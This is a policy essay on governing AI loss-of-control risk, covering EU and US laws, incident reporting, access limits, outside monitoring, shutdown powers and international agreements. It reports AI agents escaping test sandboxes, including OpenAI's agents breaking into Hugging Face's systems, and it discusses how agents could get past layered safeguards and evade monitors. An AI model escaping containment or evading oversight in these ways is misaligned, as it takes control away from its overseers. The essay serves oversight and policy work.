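Kulveit and colleagues propose that researchers estimate how much influence people still have, to make any decline visible. A government could track the share of its revenue that comes from wages, the share of AI decisions that people successfully appeal, and how long its offices can work without AI. None of these is enough by itself to measure influence. For example, a low rate of successful appeals might mean that the decisions are good or that people can't get bad ones overturned.

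Governments should publish separate scores for how well services work and for people's ability to change them, because Gamba and colleagues' spam case shows that the two can move in opposite directions. A combined score would hide the gap between them. A country that scores 0.9 for how well its services work and 0.1 for people's ability to change them would average 0.5, the same as a country that scores 0.5 on both.

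*Position* proposes that governments tax the use of AI before they lose the incentive to do so. The revenue could support people who lose their wages. But unless citizens had a firm legal right to the money, the tax would also make the state depend more on AI companies, which is the danger in the comparison with oil.

Chin and colleagues suggest that humanity should make large changes to its goals slowly. They note that some people already welcome the idea of AI as humanity's successor, and argue that a society should have time to see whether such an ideal benefits anyone before acting on it. They think the slowness of bodies like the United Nations may help with this. But delay can also let damage grow. Thirteen years passed between the first warning about the ozone layer and the Montreal Protocol, and CFCs kept accumulating during that time. Slow deliberation is better suited to steps that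 people can't undo, such as giving AI systems the right to own property, than to repairing damage already under way.

AI could help more people take part in public decisions. In an experiment described in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026), 746 people helped to set an AI safety budget in three ways. They liked personally joining a discussion with AI agents best, having an agent represent them second, and giving their views to a single AI system that then decided alone least. These preferences matter for consent, but they can't show which method would lead to better policy. People can't attend every discussion, so having an agent vote for them may be the realistic alternative to having no vote. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes such representatives as promising but expresses doubt that they should replace people completely.

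### Rules modelled on those for large banks

Chin and colleagues suggest giving AI companies duties similar to those of banks whose failure could endanger the whole financial system. Regulators drew up a list of these banks after the 2008 financial crisis. The rules sort them into five levels, and banks at higher levels must hold more capital to absorb losses. Regulators keep the top level empty so that banks know they would face stricter requirements if they grew into it. Banks on the list also face closer supervision and must plan how they could fail in an orderly way.

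An AI company could get a similar score based on how many hospitals, banks and public offices would stop working without it. The duties would need to differ, because spare money doesn't help a hospital whose software is down. Instead of extra capital, AI companies would keep spare computing power and a tested way to move customers to another supplier. If a supplier with 40% of the market failed, the others would have to handle two-thirds more work than usual. With five equal suppliers, the remaining four would have to handle only 25% more, so the safeguard would cost less in a more even market.

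The banking rules have a mixed record. Credit Suisse was on the list when it collapsed in March 2023. Instead of using the plan they had prepared, the Swiss authorities arranged for its rival UBS to buy it. The purchase avoided a wider crisis but left Switzerland with one even larger bank. Duties that grow with size do spare small newcomers, who might otherwise be unable to afford them. Chin and colleagues would also give newcomers financial support and access to data and computing power.

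### Does diversity conflict with limiting dangerous systems?

Having more suppliers makes a general outage less likely, but each additional company that builds a very dangerous system could lose control of it. Suppose each developer has a 2% chance a year of a serious accident, independently of the others. The chance of at least one accident in a year is then about 6% with three developers and about 33% with 20. A small group of developers is also easier to inspect and can reach an agreement more easily.

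For the most dangerous AI systems, preventing accidents conflicts with spreading power among many companies. A single accident could harm everyone, so 19 careful companies don't make up for a careless one. Limiting how many companies can build these systems gives the remaining ones more power, which makes close public supervision more important.

Most organisations don't need the most capable AI systems. A hospital, for example, can plan its shifts with a much weaker model. A government could therefore restrict who trains the most capable models while encouraging many suppliers of ordinary ones. It could also require hospitals to be able to switch suppliers and to manage for a while without AI. This approach works less well if suppliers train their models on the outputs of the same few powerful ones, because a hospital could then switch suppliers and still get the same mistakes.

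## Laws, monitoring and emergency plans

The main laws on advanced AI in Europe and the United States require developers to look for dangers, write safety plans and report serious incidents. They do not limit who may build advanced AI, and they leave most decisions about acceptable risk to the companies. Governments have done much less to prepare to stop a dangerous system or repair any damage it causes.

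### What developers must do before anything goes wrong

The EU's AI Act sets special duties for providers of the most capable general-purpose models. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, they must evaluate their models, assess and reduce risks to society at large, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes how to meet these duties. A company decides in advance how much risk it will accept, measures the risks, and adds safeguards until the risks fall below that level. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* lists loss of control among the risks a company must examine, along with manipulation, cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. According to the law firm BCLP, the company also sends the EU's AI Office a report on the model before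 releasing it.

Companies don't have to sign the Code, and Meta refused to in 2025. The Act's duties apply either way, but signing makes it easier for a company to show that it meets them.

The European Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test models, order changes and have a model withdrawn from the European market, according to Gao (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese news outlet Yicai.

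California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of their own models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Ordinary product rules would not cover incidents at this stage, such as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during training and evaluation. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties but sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents.

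| | European Union | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Who has the main duties | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Developers of the largest models, with revenue above $500 million | Much the same as in California |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
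| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation |

Under the European fines that Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. A fine that large might well change a decision about when to release a model, but a fine of $1 million probably wouldn't.

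All these laws rely heavily on companies setting their own limits and keeping to them, so a careless company may be able to comply by setting loose limits. The Commission can challenge limits it considers too loose, but it needs experts to do so. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the Commission's evaluation unit has 36 people.

It is too early to know how well the laws prevent incidents. The European duties and California's law did not prevent OpenAI's agents from getting past their restrictions, though both already applied at the time. The laws may have prevented other incidents by making companies check their models more carefully, but nobody can count incidents that did not happen.

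Brandt School's *The AI Agent that Escaped the Sandbox* proposes a more specific duty, with regulators setting minimum standards for isolating test environments from outside networks, much as building codes require fire doors however well the occupants behave. An inspector can check whether a test computer is connected to the internet much more easily than whether a company has estimated its loss-of-control risk correctly. Such a rule could also have helped in Anthropic's four incidents, where someone had connected a test to the internet by mistake.

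### Limits on where agents work and what they can reach

Researchers still know little about which abilities and tendencies would lead an AI system to escape control. Stix and colleagues therefore propose limiting three things that people can control more directly: the system's deployment context (its job and setting), its affordances (the resources through which it could affect the world), and its permissions (what it may do with those resources). For example, the connection between a hospital's AI agent and the pharmacy is an affordance, and the agent's authority to order drugs without asking anyone is a permission.

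Under this proposal, an organisation would first decide whether the context is high-stakes, such as power grids, military operations or AI research, and test whether a failure could spread to connected systems. It would then apply least privilege, giving the AI system only the affordances and permissions it needs for its task. Stix and colleagues also warn that a more advanced system might persuade a poorly informed user to give it more access. This is a good reason for someone other than the agent's everyday user to approve such changes.

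These limits help even when nobody knows whether an agent has the wrong goal or has just made a mistake. But no law requires them in this form, and organisations have the strongest reasons to loosen them where they matter most. For example, AI research is on the list of high-stakes contexts, and it is also the work leading AI companies are most eager to automate.

Stix and colleagues expect this pressure to lead to a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have enough access and ability to cause a loss of control if something triggers it. The trigger could be misalignment or an ordinary malfunction, so solving alignment would not remove the danger. They conclude that society is very likely to face a loss-of-control threat eventually, partly because small yearly risks accumulate. A constant risk of 1% a year adds up to 63% over a century, and 0.1% a year adds up to about 10%. However,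 they don't estimate the yearly risk, so a government can't use their argument to judge whether to expect a threat in five years or in 200. The argument is more useful as a reason to keep safeguards in place permanently, since a system can still malfunction after behaving well for ten years.

### Why OpenAI's incident fell below California's threshold

California's law counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. It also counts cases where a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happened outside a test designed to provoke it. California officials said the Hugging Face incident did not meet the threshold for mandatory reporting, according to Zaheed Kara's September 2026 policy brief for GovAI, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

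The European rules worked a little better, since OpenAI did notify the EU authorities. But the rules don't require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share what they learn. Gao reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post. The notification may have come after the post, in which case the formal system gave the EU little extra warning.

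Even the companies involved needed time to work out what had happened. Five days after Hugging Face reported the intrusion, OpenAI confirmed that its agents were responsible, according to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*. If OpenAI had stayed silent, investigators might have needed much longer.

GovAI recommends that governments:

- require reports of near misses, including those during training, testing and internal use
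- require independent investigations of serious cases
- make it easier to trace an agent to its owner
- specify which records developers must keep
- try out legal protection for companies that report early and honestly
- check that developers fix the problem, and pass on the lessons to others.

Near misses are especially useful when disasters are rare, because people can learn from them before anyone gets hurt. But leading companies have investigated tens of thousands of episodes, and a regulator could not read a full report on each. A workable rule might require companies to submit monthly counts of minor episodes and to promptly report a few kinds that matter even without damage, such as an agent getting out of its test environment or hiding what it has done.

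An independent investigation would also go further than the outside review OpenAI arranged from METR. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* points out that METR's review covered specific questions and did not search comprehensively for root causes. Companies do sometimes disclose incidents voluntarily. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, report that the company was also introducing a new process for staff to report safety problems. The Loss of Control Observatory has called for companies to disclose incidents more widely, because outsiders otherwise depend on users noticing and posting about them.

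Some people who think companies already escape blame too easily worry about protecting those that report incidents. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object that the UN's scientific panel treated the Hugging Face incident mainly as a failure of model alignment. They argue that talk of "loss of control" makes corporate misconduct seem like a technical mystery and draws attention away from ordinary legal liability.

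They are right that a company chooses how to isolate its tests and should answer for choosing badly. But liability is weaker against harms that no company could pay for, and it does little when an incident causes almost no damage but reveals a serious danger. A law could also combine the two approaches by barring regulators from basing a fine on an honest report while still letting Hugging Face sue for its losses.

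### Looking for signs from outside

Companies hold most of the evidence about their own AI systems, so Bollinger and colleagues examined what outsiders could detect from public sources. They reviewed the literature and interviewed 14 experts in fields such as cybersecurity, human rights investigations and AI safety. One threat they consider is an agent that escapes from its original environment and gathers resources by itself. The other is an agent that an institution has legitimately installed, but that goes beyond what its operators intended. They consider the second threat more urgent because it requires only abilities that AI systems already have.

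The experts list 12 kinds of trace. Conversations that users post online are among the most useful and the easiest to collect, and the Observatory already gathers them. Procurement records and budgets can show that an institution is becoming dependent on AI. For example, a hospital's accounts might show that it had stopped paying its planners, long before an outage revealed that it needed them. The experts also mentioned agents that do far more than a task requires, or that use very sophisticated methods for a trivial purpose.

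Another trace is network traffic to the few cloud companies that run the most capable models. An agent that relies on such a model must contact one of these companies whenever it reasons about what to do next, even if it has moved to other computers. Bollinger and colleagues call this the most reliable structural point for detection. But the cloud companies hold much of the relevant data, and an agent that runs entirely on its owner's machines leaves far fewer traces for outsiders to find.

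Any monitor of this kind would also produce many false alarms. Suppose that ten out of a million agents are out of control, and that a monitor detects nine of them but wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others. It would raise about 1,009 alarms, only nine of them real. That many false alarms may be acceptable if each one prompts someone to check a log, but not if each one automatically shuts down a hospital's software.

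Bollinger and colleagues say that nobody has validated their methods against confirmed cases of loss of control, and that nobody can detect a case in real time or with high confidence from public sources alone. They propose an international monitoring body, independent of AI companies and of any one country, with long-term funding from outside the industry. This body could compare signs across companies and find patterns that no single company would recognise. It would still need legal access to companies' records to find out whether a suspicious sign meant anything.

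### Lessons from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI noted that no organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern. In the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), panel member Qinghua Lu mentions incident reporting, independent scrutiny and layers of safeguards as practices that other high-risk industries already use.

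Aviation has the best record of learning from near misses. Since 1976, American pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report mistakes confidentially to NASA, which doesn't regulate them. The regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation reported within ten days, but this protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. Separate investigators study crashes to find the cause rather than to punish anyone. Flying has become much safer, though better engines, radar and training also contributed.

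Nuclear plants rely on several barriers so that a single failure doesn't release radiation. Five months after the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, governments agreed on a treaty to warn one another of accidents that could cross borders. In cybersecurity, people who find a flaw usually tell the software's maker privately and publish it once a fix is available.

The comparison fails because an AI system, unlike an aircraft, may look for ways around its safety equipment. Suppose a system has three barriers, and each fails once in 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a million attempts. But an agent that has found a way past one barrier may be good at passing others. If it then has an even chance of passing each of the remaining two, it gets through all three once in 400 attempts. More barriers still help, but much less than an engineer used to valves and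 pumps would expect.

Safety practices from other industries only partly carry over to AI. Inspectors can weigh and count uranium, but a model's weights are harder to track because people can copy them onto a disk. An airline may fly the same type of aircraft for 30 years, so lessons from one crash remain useful, while AI companies replace their models within months. A software company can often correct a faulty line of code, but a tendency a model learned in training may have no single place to correct. Lu accepts that existing practices may not be enough for more capable agents. Reporting systems carry over best because they depend on people's willingness to be honest, not on how the machine works.

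### Who can order a shutdown?

Incident reports due within days or weeks help people learn from an incident, but they arrive much too late to stop one. Usually the company running the AI system has to switch it off. If the company can't or won't, the government needs legal authority to order a shutdown, somebody to use that authority and a practical way to enforce the order.

The European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model, but its powers mainly cover what companies supply to the European market. A withdrawal order would not recall copies outside Europe and might not stop an experiment in an American laboratory. California's law lets the state receive reports and seek fines, but doesn't give it a special power to order a shutdown. An American law from the 1930s allows the president to close or take over communications facilities in wartime or under threat of war, though lawyers disagree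 about whether it covers the internet. British ministers can make temporary emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. No government has tested such powers on an AI system that was out of control.

Stix and colleagues call for emergency plans that are broad and easy to carry out. They cite a 2025 report from RAND, an American research organisation. In it, Somani and colleagues focus on detecting an incident, alerting the right people and containing the system, and they recommend agreeing definitions and procedures in advance. This is sensible because an argument over whether an event counts as loss of control could use up the time available to stop it. A plan should also name the official who decides, a deputy, and the data centres they would have to call. Drills could show whether anyone answers the phone at night, but not whether a capable system would find a way round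 the plan.

If an AI system had already spread widely, governments would have few good options. In another RAND paper from 2025, Michael Vermeer considered shutting down the internet worldwide, destroying electronics with electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions, and releasing specialised AI to hunt the system down. Each option could fail or do enormous damage, so early containment is much more valuable than a last-resort plan.

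### Getting services back

An emergency plan also has to cover the people who lose a service when an AI system is switched off. Recovery depends on hospitals and banks maintaining backups, spare suppliers and fallback staff, which governments can require them to do.

Britain is strengthening its rules for a related reason. In November 2026 a cyberattack forced services at its work and pensions ministry offline. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) says the attack was probably enabled by AI tools and promises to pass a bill with tougher cybersecurity rules for essential services such as health, energy and water. Organisations would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The bill also covers data centres, but the government had promised only to review whether its own services should come under the new rules. These measures concern attacks by people as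 much as AI systems that act on their own, which is useful because pensioners need their payments whichever of them causes the disruption.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also gives recovery more weight than the first edition did. It adds societal resilience as a fourth main area of research because a growing number of incidents show that prevention is not enough. This gives governments a reason to plan for failures as well as try to prevent them.

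### What scientists and states have agreed

The Singapore Consensus had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. All took part as individuals, including staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei. On loss of control, they prioritised tests that still work when a model detects that it is being tested, and ways to check AI systems that now oversee other AI systems inside companies. They describe the result as a scientific consensus and "not a policy document", so it is not binding. They also write that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, which suggests that companies lack incentives as much as knowledge.

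Governments find it harder to agree on rules than scientists do on research. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN conference in Geneva agreed to start drafting rules on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. The United States and Russia, whose large armed forces could use such weapons, have both opposed a legally binding treaty. A treaty without these two countries would leave out some of the states it most needs to restrain.

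Some scientists and former politicians want governments to agree on "red lines", meaning things that no AI system may do or that no one may use it for. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people supported the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asked governments to agree on such lines by the end of 2026. In an earlier statement, Chinese and Western scientists had proposed banning AI systems that copy or improve themselves without explicit human approval. Also in September 2025, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios told the UN that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" over AI. Some American politicians disagree, and 80,000 Hours mentions a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders to "ban superintelligence".

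The newest proposal comes from the British prime minister, Andy Burnham. On 30 November 2026 he called for an international agreement to keep people in control of AI, which he wants the G20 group of large economies to adopt while Britain leads it in 2027. His government names four aims:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents.
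- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good.

Burnham was responding to a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes the institute's view that AI systems that improve themselves without human involvement had come "a lot closer in recent months". The institute believed that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, but said it was "highly uncertain". It also found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems.

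These aims are broad enough for most governments to accept, but they leave unclear what companies would have to stop doing. AI systems already do much of the work of developing their successors, so it is unclear when a rule against self-improvement "without human control" would begin to apply. A company could have one employee approve each new training run and claim to comply. A stronger rule would require people who can explain what has changed in the new model and have the authority to reject it. The institute has promised details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

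### Would rivals comply?

A state that suspects its rivals of cheating has a reason to cheat too. Inspectors can find large data centres and count their chips, so they can check some limits on training new models. Limits on self-improvement are harder to check, because the same computers that serve customers could also run AI research. Inspectors would need to know what the computers were running, which companies and armies would be reluctant to reveal.

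Cautious companies also have only a limited lead to give up. The Singapore Consensus cites estimates that freely downloadable models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. If the leaders stopped and everyone else continued at the same pace, the rest could reach the leaders' present level in a year or less. A pause by a few companies could give them time to fix a known problem, but it could not delay a dangerous ability for long unless the followers paused too.

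States can still agree on measures that are useful even if some states don't take part, such as shared tests, emergency phone lines and warnings about runaway agents. A country that warns its neighbours about a runaway agent loses little, and the warning may later protect it from an attack by copies of the same agent. These measures would also give officials in rival countries some practice in dealing with one another before a crisis, though they would not settle how fast anyone may develop AI.

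Rules can also use the wrong definition. California's injury threshold meant that the Hugging Face incident didn't have to be reported, although the UN panel considered it important enough for its first brief. The American and European laws select models largely by the amount of computing used to train them, so they could miss a smaller model that becomes dangerous once someone gives it tools and wide access. A looser rule would cover more cases but give officials more reports than they could handle. Lawmakers could reduce the damage from a bad definition by letting regulators revise thresholds every year, with published reasons, instead of waiting for a new law.

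### When the emergency measure is the danger

A government that can quickly cut off a dangerous AI system can use the same power to silence its critics. Iran shut down almost all internet access during protests in 2019, and the same measure would have worked against a runaway AI agent. Emergency powers meant to keep AI under human control could therefore cause citizens to lose control over their government.

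Some constitutional limits on emergency powers are well suited to this danger. In Britain, emergency regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days even if it does, though ministers can make new ones. A law on AI emergencies could also bar the official who orders a shutdown from extending it, and limit the order to named systems. With such limits, an order could lapse after 30 days while a dangerous system is still running, and Parliament might be slow to act.

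Using AI to end a crisis involves a similar risk. If agents attack computer networks faster than people can respond, a government may release its own agents to find and stop them. Those agents would need access to hospitals, banks and power stations, and the government would have to grant it within hours, with no time for the usual tests. If the agents worked well, officials would hesitate to remove them in case the attackers returned, and after a few years perhaps nobody would remember how to defend the networks without them.

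The British government has already set aside money for AI-powered cyber defences, so it could decide these questions before an attack. It could test the defending agents on copies of the networks, limit each agent's access to a single sector, and make that access expire on a set date unless someone renews it. A human team would also need to practise running the defence without the agents. The team would be slower, so in a fast attack the government might have to choose between losing some services for a while and trusting software it could no longer easily remove.
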